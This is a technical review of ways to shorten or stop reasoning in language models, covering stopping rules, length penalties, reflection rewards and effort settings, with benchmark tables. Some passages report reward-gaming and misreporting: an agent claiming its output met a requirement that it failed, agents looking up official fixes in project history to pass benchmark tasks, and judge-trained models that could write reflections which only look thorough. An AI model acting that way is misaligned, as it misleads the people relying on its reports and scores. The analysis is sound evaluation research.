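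Requiring less agreement between trial answers before stopping saves more tokens but can greatly reduce accuracy. *CALM* (2026) tested a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 that stopped as soon as consecutive trial answers matched. It scored 46.0% on Olympiad Bench, compared with 56.4% for full reasoning. Letting the model continue past that point but suppressing certain trigger words kept accuracy about the same as with full reasoning and saved 19.9% of the remaining tokens.

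*Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) describes a gate that uses a linear probe instead of trial answers. The gate stops the model at the first step where the probe's confidence that further reasoning is unnecessary reaches a chosen threshold.

A good stopping rule has to compare the chance that the current answer is right with the chance that the model's final answer would be. *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (2026) gives the example of two traces that each have a 50% chance of ending in the right answer. The current answer has a 75% chance of being right in the first trace and a 25% chance in the second. Stopping therefore raises expected accuracy in the first and lowers it in the second, but a probe that predicts only the final outcome would score them the same.

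### Ten stopping rules on new tasks

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Early Stopping in Large Reasoning Models*, retested ten published rules on five models and eight benchmarks. They recorded one full trace per run and replayed it for every rule, so that differences between traces could not favour one of them. Their token counts include trial answers. These are average accuracies for some of the rules on three mathematics and two science or general-knowledge benchmarks:

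| Rule | Basis for stopping | gpt-oss-20b | Qwen3.5-9B | R1-Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full reasoning | none | 82.4% | 82.1% | 76.6% |
| Statistical Early Exit | uncertainty statistics | 82.4% | 84.1% | 76.6% |
| PUMA | trial answers and earlier reasoning | 79.9% | 78.4% | 73.8% |
| DEER | confidence in a short trial answer | 77.3% | 74.0% | 72.7% |
| Answer Convergence | agreement between trial answers | 74.1% | 72.1% | 72.1% |
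| Thought Calibration | probe on hidden states | 66.1% | 51.9% | 55.3% |
| TERMINATOR | larger learned predictor | 45.0% | 63.3% | 28.6% |
| No reasoning | none | 38.1% | 51.3% | 26.9% |

Statistical Early Exit kept its accuracy mainly because it rarely stopped early enough to save much. The other rules shortened the reasoning more but lost more accuracy, and none was best across models and tasks. For most of them, the most common failure was stopping before the model had reached a reliable answer. Nguyen and colleagues had to retrain Thought Calibration and TERMINATOR on competition mathematics, which may explain some of the two methods' poor results.

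The savings did not carry over well to other kinds of task. On programming problems, DEER lowered Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy from 53.0% to 44.5%. On two tests of factual accuracy, Qwen3.5-4B scored 46.5% with DEER and 52.4% with no reasoning at all, which also used fewer tokens. The main programming comparison excluded rules that need complete trial answers because they require too much computation.

Nguyen and colleagues argue that much better rules are possible. Their evidence is an "oracle" that tries 12 token budgets on each question and picks the smallest one that gives a right answer. It raised gpt-oss-20b's average in mathematics and science from 82.4% to 89.4% with fewer tokens. This makes early stopping look more promising than it is, because the oracle uses the answer key and has 12 chances to match it. On a multiple-choice question with four options, 12 independent guesses would include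 the right one 97% of the time. The model's 12 answers aren't independent, but some of the gain must still come from luck.

In a more cautious test of whether extra reasoning spoils right answers, researchers stopped traces at random points and generated eight answers from each. Accuracy fell between earlier and later points slightly more than chance would explain, by 1.2 percentage points on average. Further reasoning therefore does lose some right answers, but too few for stopping early to bring an easy gain.

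A model may continue reasoning in its answer after its reasoning phase is stopped early. Nearly half of Qwen3.5-4B's answers after an early stop contained signs of continued reasoning, such as "wait" or a new thinking tag. Answers from gpt-oss-20b almost never did.

### Penalising length in training

Training can make a model write less without any software watching its trace. The simplest reward for this is

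R = C − λL

where C is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, L is the length in thousands of tokens, and λ is the penalty per thousand. Here is how it scores a long right answer and a short wrong one:

| λ | Right answer, 10,000 tokens | Wrong answer, 500 tokens | Higher reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.90 | −0.005 | right answer |
| 0.05 | 0.50 | −0.025 | right answer |
| 0.12 | −0.20 | −0.06 | wrong answer |

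A right answer of 10,000 tokens scores below a wrong one of 500 when λ, the penalty per thousand tokens, exceeds 1/9.5, or about 0.105. Much smaller penalties can still train a model to give up on hard questions. Suppose reasoning for 10,000 tokens, instead of guessing in 500, raises the chance of success from 5% to 20%. The extra 9,500 tokens add 0.15 to the expected reward and 9.5λ to the penalty. At λ = 0.02 the added penalty is 0.19, so the model does better by guessing, even though any right answer still scores far above any wrong one. The reflection in the worked case uses 3,000 tokens to gain 2.5 percentage points, so it raises the expected score only if λ is below about 0.0083.

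GRPO can make this worse because it divides differences in reward by the rewards' standard deviation, which magnifies small differences. When every sampled solution to a question is wrong, a length penalty still makes the rewards differ. Four wrong solutions of 2,000, 4,000, 6,000 and 8,000 tokens get advantages of +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34, however small λ is. Even a tiny penalty therefore strongly trains the model to give shorter wrong solutions to questions it can't yet solve.

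Commercial recipes contain the same trade-off. *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs* (Raschka, 2026) reports that Moonshot AI trained Kimi K3 on simple checkable tasks with a reward of +1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and −1 for any response over its token budget. A right answer slightly over budget therefore scores worse than a wrong answer within it. Moonshot sets a separate budget for each problem, which makes this less common if the budgets are estimated well.

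For the earlier Kimi K2.5, Moonshot used a gentler method called Toggle. Training alternates between phases with and without a token budget, and the budget applies to a problem only once the model usually solves it. In a test on the K2 Thinking model, Toggle cut token use by 25% to 30% with little change in benchmark scores. Raschka adds that the model also wrote less on science and general-knowledge questions, although the training covered mathematics and programming. Most stopping rules have weaker evidence that they transfer to other subjects.

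#### Length targets and the first right answer

In 2025, Aggarwal and Welleck introduced L1, which uses reinforcement learning to train a model to meet a length limit. Just stating a limit in the prompt works poorly. In *Shorter Reasoning, Earlier Answers?*, Carlon, Ginis and Algaba (2026) tested Qwen3-14B on GPQA Diamond with different stated limits. When they raised the limit from 512 to 16,384 tokens, the median trace grew only from about 3,740 tokens to 3,925.

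Even if a model stays within the token limit, the user still has to choose that limit. A good limit depends on the problem's difficulty, which the user may not know beforehand, so *E1*, a later method, replaces the absolute number with a relative effort setting.

Among L1's successors, *Correct, Concise and Complete* (2026) addresses wasted reflection most directly. It fine-tunes a model on selected traces, then applies reinforcement learning with a penalty on tokens after the first correct answer. This shortened Qwen3-8B's responses by 28% and lowered its accuracy by 1.6 points. For Qwen3-32B, responses were 40% shorter and accuracy fell by 2.5 points. Qwen3-8B saved slightly more tokens and lost less accuracy than under Kang and colleagues' stopping rule, but the two results come from separate studies and aren't a controlled comparison.

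Penalizing only the tokens that follow the right answer should avoid some of the trouble with a flat penalty. A trace that never reaches the right answer has no such tokens, so shortening it doesn't raise the reward. But the penalty is calculated using the correct answer, which the model isn't given. A check that confirms a right answer lowers the reward, even if there was good reason to doubt the answer. The penalty could therefore also discourage checks that would have caught errors.

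### Rewarding better reflection

In *Teaching Large Reasoning Models Effective Reflection*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2026) tried to make reflection more useful rather than reduce it. They first had a model criticise its own solutions, then fine-tuned it on the critiques that reached the right verdict. Next they applied GRPO, using a strong language model such as GPT-4o to score each trace from 0 to 10. The score depended on whether the trace's reflections assessed earlier steps truthfully, proposed a correction, located the error precisely, checked it thoroughly and avoided repetition.

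The average accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 rose from 58.5% to 61.7% after fine-tuning and to 65.1% after reinforcement learning. The gains came mostly on the harder benchmarks. Accuracy rose from 39.4% to 48.1% on AIME 2025, but only from 91.9% to 92.2% on MATH-500.

To show that reflection itself improved, the researchers report an effective reflection ratio:

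ERR = reflections in right responses / all reflections

This ratio counts any reflection in a correct response as effective, even one that only confirmed the answer. It also rises when a model gets more answers right for unrelated reasons. If every response contains ten reflections and accuracy rises from 50% to 60%, the ratio rises from 0.5 to 0.6 even if the model reflects in the same way.

On AIME 2024, the published ratio rose from 0.26 before training to 0.50 afterwards, while accuracy rose from 55.6% to 63.1%. These figures imply that the average wrong response contained about 3.6 times as many reflections as the average right one before training, and about 1.7 times as many afterwards. This change would save tokens if wrong responses became shorter, but it could also mean that right responses contained more reflection, and the main results give no token counts.

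A model trained against a judge could also learn to write reflections that GPT-4o rates as thorough when they aren't. DeepSeek avoided learned judges for R1 because of the same risk.

#### Aha-Flow Distillation

In *Aha-Flow Distillation*, Wang and Peng (2026) used a language model to reword the reflection in reasoning traces. For example, "Wait, actually the formula is" became "I'm correcting myself: the formula is". The rewritten traces kept every calculation, dead end and check in the original order.

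They then used the rewritten traces in self-distillation. The student model generates a response, and a second copy of the model, the teacher, scores each token after being given a reference solution. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. In the new method, the teacher receives a rewritten trace for some questions and a short solution for the others, with a separate instruction for each kind.

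On the math competitions AIME 2025 and HMMT 2025, Qwen3-8B averaged 61.3% accuracy with the paper's method and 60.8% with ordinary self-distillation. Qwen3-4B averaged 58.6% and 57.5%, respectively. With 12 attempts at each of 60 problems, the gains are three and eight more correct solutions out of 720, so they could easily be chance. The paper reports no token counts or times. Since the rewritten traces keep every step and the finished model uses the ordinary reasoning prompt, there is no particular reason to expect the model to use fewer tokens or less time.

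The choice of reference made a bigger difference. Under ordinary self-distillation, the student scored 60.8% when its teacher had a short solution and 59.2% when its teacher had a long, reflective trace.

### Low, medium and high effort

Many commercial models now let the user set a reasoning effort. The setting changes how many tokens the model writes, while the price per token usually stays the same. OpenAI hasn't published how it trains its settings, but in the open gpt-oss models the setting is a line such as "Reasoning effort: low" in the instructions before the user's question. Raschka describes two ways to train a model to follow such a line. Developers can fine-tune the model on short traces labelled "low" and long ones labelled "high", or apply a larger length penalty in reinforcement learning when the label is "low".

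Developers combine these methods in different ways. Moonshot trained nine versions of Kimi K3, one for each combination of three effort levels and three kinds of task, and distilled them into one model. Thinking Machines Lab trained Inkling with a numerical effort value and a penalty on tokens that depended on that value. Its *Thinking effort* gives the default as 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1 and warns that named presets may correspond to different numbers. "High" therefore doesn't mean the same thing across models. In an open recipe called ThinkDial, He, Yuan and colleagues (2025) aimed for a medium mode that uses half the tokens and loses less than 10% of performance.

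#### What higher effort buys

Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, tested the settings of eight models on two sets of single questions and two sets of agent tasks. Terminal-Bench consists of 89 tasks on a computer's command line, and the team used 44 software repairs from SWE-Bench Pro. These are the results for three models at low effort and at the highest effort tested:

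| Model | AIME 2026 | GPQA Diamond | Terminal-Bench | SWE-Bench Pro, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 75.7% → 96.7% | 81.8% → 90.0% | 49.4% → 70.8% | 47.7% → 56.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.7% → 99.7% | 91.0% → 93.1% | 76.4% → 82.0% | 59.1% → 59.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 65.7% → 90.7% | 84.2% → 94.3% | 77.5% → 73.0% | 54.5% → 70.5% |

Higher effort usually helped, most of all where low effort left many problems unsolved. But on Terminal-Bench, each of the eight models solved some tasks at its lowest setting that it failed at its highest. At the level above "high", GPT-5.6 Sol failed eight tasks it had solved at "high" and solved five it had failed. Judging by its figures, Kimi K3 solved ten tasks only at low effort and six only at maximum effort.

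These losses are poor evidence that more reasoning does harm, because each agent task ran only once per setting. If a model has a 50% chance of solving a task at either setting, it will succeed at low effort and fail at high effort a quarter of the time. Forty such tasks would produce ten losses and ten gains on average. Sun and colleagues ran another benchmark four times and found reversals at rates comparable to chance. They therefore call the losses "observed reversals" and don't claim that higher effort lowered the chance of success on those tasks.

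The evidence on cost is stronger. On tasks that a model solved at every setting, the highest effort cost up to 42 times as much as the lowest. For GPT-5.6 Sol on the original SWE-Bench Pro tasks, the average cost of such a task rose from $0.27 to $1.24. Part of the increase came from the number of turns, which rose from 14.7 to 28.4, with the model rereading a longer history at each one. Switching reasoning off didn't reliably save money. Without reasoning, GPT-5.6 Luna took 21.5 turns instead of the 5.4 it took at low effort, and cost 4.6 times as much.

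The models used some of the extra turns to check their work. Claude Sonnet 5's average number of verification steps on Terminal-Bench rose from 6.6 to 12.3 on tasks it passed at both settings, and from 4.3 to 5.5 on tasks it failed at both. The additional checks did not change the result in either group. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest effort reported that its output met a numerical requirement, but the output failed the benchmark's test for that requirement, while the low-effort run passed.

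Higher effort also made agents better at finding published answers. In the original SWE-Bench Pro, GPT-5.6 Sol read the official fix in the project's history on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75.0% at the highest effort, while its solve rate rose from 61.4% to 77.3%. After the researchers removed the history and restricted internet access, it solved 59.1% of tasks at both effort levels. The apparent 16-point gain therefore came mostly or entirely from looking up answers, although a test with only 44 tasks could have missed a real benefit.

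Outside these benchmarks, the effect of reasoning effort varies even more. In *CaveBench* (2026), a test of physical reasoning from images, high effort raised the accuracy of OpenAI's Sol from 59.5% to 74.0% and lowered Gemini's from 15.5% to 8.0%.

#### Starting low and retrying

Sun and colleagues recommend naïve laddering, which means running the task at the lowest effort, checking the result, and retrying at the highest effort only if it fails. Compared with always using the highest effort, this raised GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate on Terminal-Bench from 83.0% to 88.6% and cut its cost by 17.4%. The median saving across models was 25.3% on AIME and 41.5% on GPQA Diamond. On Terminal-Bench, however, four of the eight models cost more this way.

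The gain in success is close to automatic, because laddering solves every task that either run solves and so can't do worse than the top setting alone on the same recorded runs. It also gets two attempts and a perfect check, the same advantage that made earlier self-correction experiments look successful. A fairer comparison would also give the top setting a second attempt after a failure. On AIME, the check requires the answer the user is trying to find. Laddering is more practical for programming, where a user may already have good tests. When the models had to choose an effort level from the task description alone, they did not consistently do better than a random choice.

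### Waiting time and busy servers

When tokens are limited, shorter reasoning can be more accurate simply because it finishes. Carlon and colleagues compared complete low- and medium-effort traces from the gpt-oss models with high-effort traces cut off at the same length. The lower-effort answers were 14.5 to 26.3 points more accurate. Most of the advantage at 512 tokens came from traces that had already finished, and high-effort reasoning could be more accurate if allowed to finish. Asking Qwen3-14B to reason concisely and answer early had a similar effect. It raised accuracy on general-knowledge questions from 59.7% to 63.5% at a cutoff of 512 tokens, but by 2,048 tokens the gain was uncertain.

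These experiments use tokens as a stand-in for time. Sun and colleagues also do this to include waiting time in an agent's cost. They divide its output tokens by a typical generation speed and price the resulting time at $33.54 an hour, the average US wage. Including waiting time raises laddering's saving for GPT-5.6 Terra on Terminal-Bench from 4.8% to 19.5%. They assume that the user does nothing else while waiting, and they leave out queues and the time tools take to run.

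*LOLPlay* (2026) directly measures the response times of models playing the video game *League of Legends*. GPT-6 Astra's response time more than doubled from low to high effort, while the number of tasks it completed fell from nine to six out of 36. That difference is small, but reasoning for longer is a disadvantage when the game doesn't pause. Response time didn't always increase with effort. Sol took 8.9 seconds at low effort, 11.4 at medium and 10.3 at high.

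A stopping rule can add delay if the model has to pause for each check. *Adaptive Stopping of Streamed Reasoning for Language Model Agents* (2026) avoids most of this delay by using a separate reader that processes each chunk of reasoning while the model writes the next. Waiting for the reader took up a median of 0.56% of the time per decision, and agents decided sooner than with full reasoning. The models ran on local hardware, so these measurements don't show how the method performs on a busy commercial server.

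How a server batches requests can matter far more than the length of the traces. In *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), the same 8-billion-parameter model on the same chip produced 24 tokens a second when it handled one request at a time, 654 in fixed batches of 32, and 13,392 with software that managed the batches itself. If early stopping shortens 31 of the 32 traces in a fixed batch from 10,000 tokens to 7,000 but leaves one at full length, the batch still takes 10,000 steps and finishes only slightly sooner. Software that immediately fills each free slot with a new request can use the same cut to complete more requests.

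The saving on such a server could exceed the share of tokens removed, because the last tokens in a trace require the most reading from the cache. Frequent trial answers would reduce the saving. Nguyen and colleagues assumed that the server could reuse its cache perfectly after each trial answer, and they did not measure time, memory or energy. A provider could test which effect is larger by running the same stream of requests with and without a stopping rule and counting the correct answers delivered per hour.
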